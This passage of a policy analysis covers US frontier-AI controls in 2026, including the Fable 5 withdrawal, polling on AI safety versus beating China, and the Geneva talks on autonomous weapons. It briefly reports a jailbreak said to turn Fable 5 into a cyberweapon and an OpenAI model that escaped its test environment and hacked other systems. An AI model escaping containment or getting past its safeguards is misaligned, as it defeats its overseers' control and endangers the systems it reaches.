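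Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had telephoned him that morning, reportedly arguing that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported similar calls from Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who both run companies that develop advanced models. Musk denied stopping the order. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation" and saw no need for "something doomers wanted" (doomers are people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe).

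Some officials who favored the order had also argued privately that without reviews, China could turn new American models against the United States. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had urged him to go further and make testing mandatory. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Bessent was among those who wanted the order signed.

On 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The National Security Agency, which handles electronic espionage and defends secret government networks, uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Developers and the government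 choose these partners together, and the partners use the model to protect critical infrastructure. By its own terms, the order cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* said the order was almost identical to the leaked draft, except that 90 days became 30. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which can be well before public release. So in June Trump accepted most of what he had called a threat to the American lead in May.

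### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order described a voluntary system, but ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department issued a mandatory directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a letter that day telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations, while Fable 5 was a version with stronger safeguards for the general public. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

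Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives two accounts of what followed. According to Sacks, the jailbreak made Fable 5 work as a cyberweapon, and the government resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic, the method was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would practically stop new releases. In an open letter, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view of the risk, but the government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

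The government relied on export-control powers that, Rozenshtein writes, it had never before used to control access to an AI model. Export controls can cover information as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement by letter, without the usual public consultation, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein thinks these powers fit best when a company sends abroad the numbers that make up a model, and less well when a foreigner merely uses a model running on an American company's computers.

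The department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and then lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The parties negotiated these terms in private, which left other developers to guess what the government would demand of them.

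### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI was the next company to accept a limit. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release this way. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the company objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

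In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the system is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. He adds that Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked as a threat to innovation, had only two main categories of rules for AI and cloud companies, both small by comparison. The Center usually opposes Trump, but critics on the right had predicted something similar. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a checkpoint for new models would become a political tool for whoever held power.

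The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare in October, that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share a covered model with foreign governments. A developer therefore can't tell in advance how long a review will take, the uncertainty that opponents of licensing had said they feared.

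The controls that the administration accepted cost developers more time than some of the rules it fought:

| Measure | What developers must do | Longest delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | None | Passed during the federal campaign against state laws |
| Draft order, May 2026 | Give the government early access if they choose | 90 days | Trump refused to sign |
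| Order of 2 June 2026 | Give the government early access if they choose | 30 days before trusted partners | Trump signed |
| Commerce directive, 12 June 2026 | Cut off all foreign users | 19 days for Fable 5 | Anthropic complied |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Start with a small group known to the government | 12 days until clearance | OpenAI complied |

### Why controls aimed at rivals passed

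If officials had only wanted to keep American AI development fast, they would have left SB 53 alone and hesitated over the June directive. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the new controls could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Rozenshtein argued that barring foreign employees from the most advanced models would make it hard for American companies to recruit the researchers they depend on. The administration had used similar arguments against safety rules for more than a year.

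The United States accepted the controls partly because they don't require anything of China. A rule about who may use American technology is meant to leave the rival worse off, so it avoids the usual objection to safety rules, that the rival won't accept the same limit. The first-mover belief also supports such a rule. If a frontier model is part of the prize, letting foreigners use it without safeguards looks like giving some of the prize away. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the return of the Anthropic models in these terms. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to his department's assessment of "diversion risks", the danger that controlled goods will reach the wrong people.

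The danger was also easier to picture. Officials could watch a model find flaws in real software, and the banks that might suffer had direct access to the treasury secretary. Nobody could give Trump a similar demonstration of a superintelligence escaping control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the June order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Someone who holds the first-mover belief can accept both descriptions.

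A security concern alone was not enough to get a rule accepted. The draft that Trump rejected in May had the same title and dealt with the same cyberattacks as the order he signed in June. Between the two, the order's supporters inside the administration had shortened the review and won the argument. The decision process mattered too. Opponents of the draft order had time to call the president, whereas the June directive reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply. The Commerce Department could also rely on an existing law, while a mandatory safety review would have needed a new one. Just Security had explained that Trump could not lawfully create a licensing system by executive order alone.

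Hostility to Anthropic may explain part of the June directive. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, a label it normally uses for foreign adversaries, and the two were still in court over it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the withdrawal, and the government reportedly did not plan similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that dislike was not the only reason, since OpenAI had no such quarrel with the administration.

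Controls chosen for these reasons leave gaps. The test in the June order measures hacking ability, so it wouldn't cover a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking. The administration used the threat from China to justify reviewing American models, but the reviews don't cover Chinese models. The August framework leaves out open-weight models, including the best Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them because it depends on voluntary cooperation.

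The European Union postponed AI rules for a different reason. Its officials were worried about losing business and investment, and few of them expected Europe to be first to superintelligence. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or lending were to meet strict requirements from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to move the date to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The postponement reflected the officials' worries, since it helped companies that use AI in ordinary business and left in place the duties of developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission argued that the technical standards were not ready and that simpler rules would make European companies more competitive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, doubts that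 regulation is the main cause of Europe's lag in technology and puts more blame on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration rules.

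## What voters choose between AI safety and leading China

American officials who opposed AI rules in 2025 and 2026 argued that the country had to keep its lead. In polls, most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but when polls set this goal against safety, more people usually chose safety. The exceptions show that the results depend heavily on the question asked.

### How much Americans care about leading

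Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and asked how important it was "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing" AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Forty-three per cent answered extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important (*Topline questionnaire*, 2026).

RAND found more enthusiasm for American leadership in AI in spring 2025, when it asked 2,000 adults to rate its importance from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent chose 6 or higher and 37 per cent chose 10. RAND, which funded the work from its own income and donations, concluded that Americans gave "a resounding yes" when asked whether AI was a must-win contest. That conclusion goes too far, because someone can rate leadership 7 out of 10 and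 safety 9, and RAND didn't ask what people would give up to stay ahead.

The word "race" may put some people off. American Compass, a conservative think tank, surveyed 1,000 people in May 2026, and 54 per cent thought "winning the AI race" was very or somewhat important. In Pew's survey, 77 per cent thought it at least somewhat important to be the world's leader. The surveys differed in other ways, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

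People may also want American companies to lead because of jobs or national pride, without holding the first-mover belief that the winner will dominate everyone else. RAND found that people who knew more about AI valued American leadership more, but were no more worried about China leading. It suggested that valuing American leadership came from seeing opportunities in the technology, while worry about China leading came from a broader rivalry with the country.

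Many Americans doubt that their country leads in AI. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced, 12 per cent thought the United States was, 18 per cent thought the two were about equal, and the rest were mostly unsure. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reported that only 15 per cent of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade. A politician who warns that a rule would throw away the American lead is therefore relying on a belief that only about one in eight Americans holds.

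### When safety means giving something up

In 2025 Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological competitiveness. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reported that 79 per cent of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. It also reported that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9 per cent preferred speed with fewer rules. If Gallup put both questions to everyone, at least 59 per cent must have held both views. The sponsor had no obvious interest in finding support for slower development, which makes the result more credible. But Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind, or tell them that China might benefit from slower American development.

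In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead over China. Swartz (2026) reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose stricter rules, even if that might cede the lead. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, in a survey of 2,299 voters, majorities had supported both stricter rules and slowing China's AI development. Swartz works for Change Research and names no outside sponsor. The article doesn't give percentages or the exact question wording, so the size of the majority is unclear.

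The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates caution in AI development, had found something similar in June 2024. In its poll of 1,040 Americans, reported by TIME, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. On another question, 50 per cent wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23 per cent wanted it to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage.

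The research company Public First got the opposite result at about the same time. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, asked Americans whether their country should stay at the technological frontier or develop AI responsibly, even if that meant moving more slowly and "letting other countries like China take the lead". Staying at the frontier was chosen by 43 per cent, and responsible development by 35 per cent. Dupont and colleagues don't say who paid for the poll. In the foreword, the director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urges policymakers to build public support for keeping the United States in front.

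America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people the same question twice in an undated survey. At first, 66 per cent preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 per cent preferred policies that allow it. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for limits fell to 50 per cent and support for allowing rapid development rose to 33 per cent.

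| Poll | What choosing safety would mean | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| TIME (AI Policy Institute), June 2024 | No race for a decisive advantage over China | 50% | 23% |
| America's New Majority Project, undated | Limits on development, after a reminder of the Chinese threat | 50% | 33% |
| Dupont and colleagues (Public First), May 2024 | Letting countries like China take the lead | 35% | 43% |

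In March 2026, Semafor reported a poll in which support for AI guardrails and copyright protection was more widespread than the belief that America must lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens, paid for the poll. The poll compared separate opinions and did not force a choice, so people who hold both might still pick the lead over China if they could have only one.

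### Why the polls disagree

The two polls from 2024 are the best evidence that wording matters, because opinion had little time to change between them. The AI Policy Institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter who feared China had good reason to choose it. Public First presented caution as helping China.

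The difference between Public First's result and Change Research's is harder to explain. Americans may have become more worried about AI between 2024 and 2026, or voters may be more willing to risk the U.S. lead than to let China take it. It is impossible to tell these explanations apart without the exact wording of the 2026 question.

Both sides can also cite the same survey. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. By 69 per cent to 19, they preferred a government that reviews advanced models before release to one that avoids new requirements and helps American companies move quickly. The wording favoured the first option, which listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, while the second didn't mention any danger from falling behind. By 71 per cent to 17, the same voters also put keeping AI from America's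 enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate. These answers are compatible, because a voter can want the government both to review a model before release and to keep it from China.

Support for AI safety rules is highest when the question mentions no drawbacks. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89 per cent wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a similar proposal but warned that government testing could slow American AI development and give officials too much influence over companies, 59 per cent supported it and 23 per cent opposed it. Some questions also give opponents few options. In May, the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Republican voters whether risky AI systems should go through a review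 like the one for new medicines, or need government approval before release. Only 9 per cent chose "neither", but the question didn't offer voluntary review as an option.

Most Americans in Public First's survey wanted some rules on AI, even though that survey produced the result least favourable to safety. Sixty per cent wanted companies to disclose details of their models and safety tests, and 64 per cent wanted to ban exports of advanced AI to hostile governments. People who prefer to stay at the frontier may think such rules wouldn't slow the country down much.

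### An experiment with arms-race messages

Researchers can measure the effect of wording more reliably by randomly giving similar people different messages. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) did this with 2,000 Americans. All of them first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. One group of about 500 read nothing else. The other three groups each read an additional message, which the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* prints in full:

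- The nationalist message reported calls for the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might deploy military AI that they could not understand or control. It quoted Elon Musk's view that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
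- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but thought that researchers could also use it for good.

Everyone then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. The shares who agreed were:

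| Message | Invest in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race only | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

The war-risk message reduced support for military investment and was the only message with a clear effect. The nationalist message didn't increase support. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 27 per cent decrease, which makes the change sound larger than it was. The share who agreed fell by three points, and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 per cent. The 27 per cent seems to refer to the average score, which fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2.

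This effect may not be robust. The war-risk and common-humanity messages contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents and differed only in the quotation, yet only the war-risk message changed people's answers. Musk's mention of a world war may explain the difference, or it may be due to chance. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of talking about a race, because even the comparison group had read that an arms race was beginning. The choice concerned weapons and cooperation, so it doesn't show how people would judge a safety rule for companies.

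Many respondents saw no conflict between military investment and cooperation. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.05 between the ratings of the two policies, so respondents who favoured military investment were about as likely as others to favour cooperation. The correlation was still weak, at −0.12, among those who had read the war-risk message.

### Later experiments

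Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a larger experiment for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025, with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. They randomly varied whether a proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

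Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much. Americans were among the strongest supporters of safety. People in the other five countries preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this pattern to trade and environmental politics, where people's views reflect their country's competitive position. They didn't tell respondents that a rival would gain from a safety rule, so the experiment doesn't test the argument officials use.

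A pilot study with 42 people, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, tested whether a scenario in which AI causes a national conflict changes people's estimates of the chance that the United States and China would both pause AI development. The estimate was 19 per cent with the scenario and 13 per cent without it. The sample is far too small to rely on, and people's predictions about a pause may differ from their wishes. A better experiment would describe the same safety rule to everyone and mention China to only half of them, but no large study seems to have done this.

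Survey respondents also judge a race from outside. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks. A voter who supports safety rules today might likewise accept more risk after hearing that China had overtaken the United States.

### Party, age and trust in China

Republicans and Democrats disagree more about whether the United States should lead or coordinate with other countries on AI than about safety rules. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 voters in May and found that about six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act independently on AI, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with others. By contrast, 62 per cent of Republicans and 70 per cent of Democrats in the AI Policy Institute's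 survey wanted a compulsory safety review.

The gap widens when pollsters ask about regulation in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 77 per cent of Democrats but 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggest a reason. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and disliked the idea of "more regulation", but were more receptive to specific measures such as government tests and an emergency off switch.

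Older Americans care most about the US leading in AI and also worry most about the technology. Pew found that 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, against 26 per cent of those under 30. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 73 per cent of the oldest voters were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41 per cent of those under 35.

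Most Americans agree with the officials on one of the five premises, that the rival will not accept the same limit. America's New Majority Project found that 74 per cent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, including 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats. Some conservative men in the Engagious focus groups feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement that would limit both countries. Focus groups can't show how common this view is, and Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules.

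The same groups responded more to an incident than to predictions. In July, Engagious cited warnings by Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about catastrophic risks, but these failed to convince conservatives. In August, it described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then took the larger dangers much more seriously. This fits the White House's reaction to Mythos earlier that year, though the comparison was not randomised.

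### What Chinese surveys can show

China Brief's *Survey* (2024), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, describes a poll of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. About 85 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, although 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. Twenty-six per cent agreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 61 per cent disagreed. Only 35 per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, and 43 per cent opposed it. In an American poll in 2023, about 60 per cent supported a similar pause.

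Students at China's two most elite universities don't represent the country, and people in an authoritarian state may hide opinions that could get them into trouble. The researchers promised anonymity but collected students' WeChat IDs to pay them. They point out that the answers on regulation and cooperation, the two most political questions, matched the government's position. Those are also the answers that matter most for an agreement with the United States. The researchers also didn't ask whether students would accept slower Chinese progress in return for American restraint.

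Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed a broader sample of 2,036 Chinese people, though these respondents faced the same political pressures. They were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, but their preference for safety over innovation was too weak to be statistically significant. Together, the two surveys suggest that educated Chinese people accept government control of AI more readily than a slowdown. The surveys are poor evidence of how the public would react to a treaty, and Chinese leaders don't have to win competitive elections.

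### Why public opinion has changed federal policy so little

Federal policy matches public opinion on some points and contradicts it on others. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found 64 per cent support for export controls on AI, which the administration was already using. But only 16 per cent wanted to bar states from regulating AI, as Trump had been trying to do. Voters also preferred mandatory reviews of new models to voluntary ones, by 65 per cent to 22.

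There is some evidence that influential people think differently from the public. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, studied attitudes to China among nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals. Their opinions varied, but many complained of groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter had noticed professional pressure. Neither study connects these attitudes to a particular decision about AI.

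Politicians may also ignore the polls because few people vote on AI. A large majority in a poll doesn't show that anyone would change their vote. The Human Artistry Campaign calls guardrails a "vote-moving issue", but it was campaigning for them. An April poll by Fox News (2026) found voters closely divided on which party would handle AI better, with 51 per cent choosing the Democrats and 46 per cent the Republicans. A legislator may therefore risk little by disappointing the 80 per cent who want safety rules, and more by angering a campaign fund with over $100 million to spend. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it decided a vote in Congress.

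Vague support is also easy to undermine. Opponents of a specific bill can argue that it would help China, and the before-and-after poll suggests this argument could win over about one voter in seven. Supporters do better when they can point to a familiar harm, which may be why the Senate protected state laws on children's safety and musicians' voices in 2025. The White House moved closer to what most voters wanted when it began reviewing frontier models a year later, but officials were reacting to Mythos, and there is no sign that the polls persuaded them.

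## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Most governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons, which can choose a target and attack it without a person approving the strike. They have discussed such rules at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014, but any single country can block a decision there, and several military powers have resisted a treaty. On 21 November 2026 the countries agreed to start drafting rules, but they did not settle whether the rules would be binding.

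GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts, covers any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A drone ordered to destroy any tank in a certain valley would count, because the drone selects which tank to hit, even though a person chose the valley and the type of target. A drone that a person steers and fires by remote control isn't autonomous. Not all autonomous weapons rely on AI, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

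### What the rules would forbid and require

The draft, as it stood in December 2025, builds on the laws of war, which already forbid attacks on civilians. It would ban the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. For the rest it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which means that states should:

- keep each weapon under a responsible chain of command
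- limit its targets, its area and time of operation, and the number of attacks it can make by itself
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure they can switch it off in time, or that it can disable itself

States should also test the weapons realistically and review any modification that significantly affects how they find and attack targets.

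The draft does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander could set a gun to fire at any drone that came within three kilometres during the next hour, and then leave it alone.

The experts adopted a weaker version on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, and no longer banned weapons with uncontrollable effects. Austria blamed a few delegations that had demanded changes at the last minute. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to go further than either version and ban autonomous weapons that target people.

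### From 2014 to November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reports that a push for a ban failed in 2021, with the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. President Biden's delegation preferred a "non-binding code of conduct", according to Truthout's *Biden Administration Rejects Calls for Ban on “Killer Robots”*, so American opposition to a treaty predates the second Trump administration.

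In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, supporters of regulation win easily. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that a December 2024 resolution passed 166 to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. But the resolution only set up more discussions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains that a few states, notably the United States, had vigorously opposed ordering treaty negotiations. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to the Red Cross, cited in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

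Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference because it wanted observers to speak only at the end, a demand no other state supported. The United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the majority gave way during the last night. Under the text at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

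The expert group now has two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference did not decide whether the instrument will forbid anything, and a single country can still block a binding protocol after that.

### What the main states want

Russia told the September meeting that existing law covers weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

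The United States was more conciliatory. It praised the experts' report, asked for several more years of detailed legal and technical work, and suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they follow the laws of war. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, said the Americans looked for a compromise in November while Russia deliberately obstructed one. But the United States has become warier of any international process. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI in 2025, after supporting a similar one a year earlier, because it feared the resolution would be a first step towards global governance.

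China said in September that it supported continuing to develop rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. Antena 3 lists it among the states open to a new protocol in November. China may have been sincere, but it risked little by taking that position while Russia was certain to object. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain in February 2026 signed a non-binding declaration on military AI. Neither China nor the United States signed it.

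Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the treaty negotiations. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument. Many of them have no advanced weapons industry and would give up little. But Pakistan faces a nuclear-armed rival and still joined 38 other states in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Singapore made the best argument for waiting. It hopes for binding rules eventually, but told the September meeting that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would hardly be effective.

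### The argument from speed

At the summit in Spain, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans called limits on military AI a "prisoner's dilemma", according to BTW Media. Countries support responsible use in theory but fear that their enemies won't follow the same rules. The fear is strongest where a rule would slow a weapon down in combat.

Suppose 30 attack drones approach a base at 50 metres a second, and the defenders detect them five kilometres away, which leaves 100 seconds to respond. If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the defenders can fire at only ten drones, and at least 20 get through. A system that needs no approval might stop most of the 30. Autonomy also helps an attacker, because one person can send out many drones at once and the drones can carry on after the enemy jams their radio links. An army that requires human approval could therefore lose to one that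 doesn't, even if their weapons are otherwise equally good.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated all of military AI as a race in a memo of 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, sent to senior military leaders. "Speed wins", he wrote, and he told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

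To put this into practice, the memo requires the military to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they hold up rapid fielding, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In June, Trump signed a memorandum that, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), puts speed of adoption first across defence and intelligence.

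Hegseth's claim is mostly about how fast the military adopts AI, and the memo doesn't order weapons to fire without human approval. It also offers no evidence that delay is the greater risk. Whether it is surely depends on the system. The memo covers chatbots for three million staff as well as AI agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (finding and striking a target). An error in an office chatbot wastes time, while an error in choosing a target can kill people or start a war.

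The argument from combat speed is also weaker against the Geneva draft than against a complete ban. The base in the example could defend itself automatically under the December text if commanders had set limits on where, when and at what the system could fire. The draft would place a greater burden on armies that want to use drones to hunt for targets over a wide area, or to change their software every week. At the September meeting, the United States and France said that states still had to work out how to review modified weapons.

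### Checking what software can do

An autonomous drone and one that needs human approval can have identical hardware. A drone might use its camera and onboard computer to find a tank, then wait for an operator to press a button before it fires. A software update can remove the need for approval. An inspector could not detect this change by counting drones, and would learn only about the version installed that day by reading the code.

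The chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, recorded in September that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intent. The United Nations transcript shows that the group had rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A definition based on capability prevents a state from exempting a weapon by describing its autonomous mode as a backup. The definition is harder to apply to a drone that would gain the capability with its next update. Including such drones would extend the rules to a great many ordinary ones, but otherwise a state could comply in peacetime and install the update when a war begins.

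States are also unwilling to show each other their software. Turkey said for the record that it didn't read the experts' report as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. The December draft doesn't provide for international inspectors, and each state would review its own weapons.

Observing the weapons in use may not help much with monitoring either, because public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack, as Anews notes. Stop Killer Robots says that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, while experts cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* say there is no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use. The hydrogen bomb was far easier to monitor because its tests could be detected.

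But if a state can break the rules with a software update, other states can respond the same way. A state that had the software ready could switch its own drones to autonomous mode within days of discovering a violation, so the violator's head start might be short. The drawback is that every state would then want to develop and test such software in advance, which many treaty supporters hope to prevent.

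### Why a military might want limits

Armies have military reasons to avoid weapons they can't rely on. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, which makes it hard to plan an attack or keep friendly troops out of danger. A Red Cross legal adviser quoted by IBTimes UK warned that current systems handle context poorly and are very likely to misidentify targets. In 2024, Norway's Eivind Vad Petersson argued in Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* that breaking the laws of war with autonomous weapons also makes military operations less effective, and gave Gaza as an example.

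Testing therefore makes sense even if an enemy skips it. The Pentagon had accepted this before Hegseth's memo. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a Pentagon directive that required a legal review, rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic trials before the military could field an autonomous weapon. Because the directive is department policy, Hegseth's board might be able to waive parts of it.

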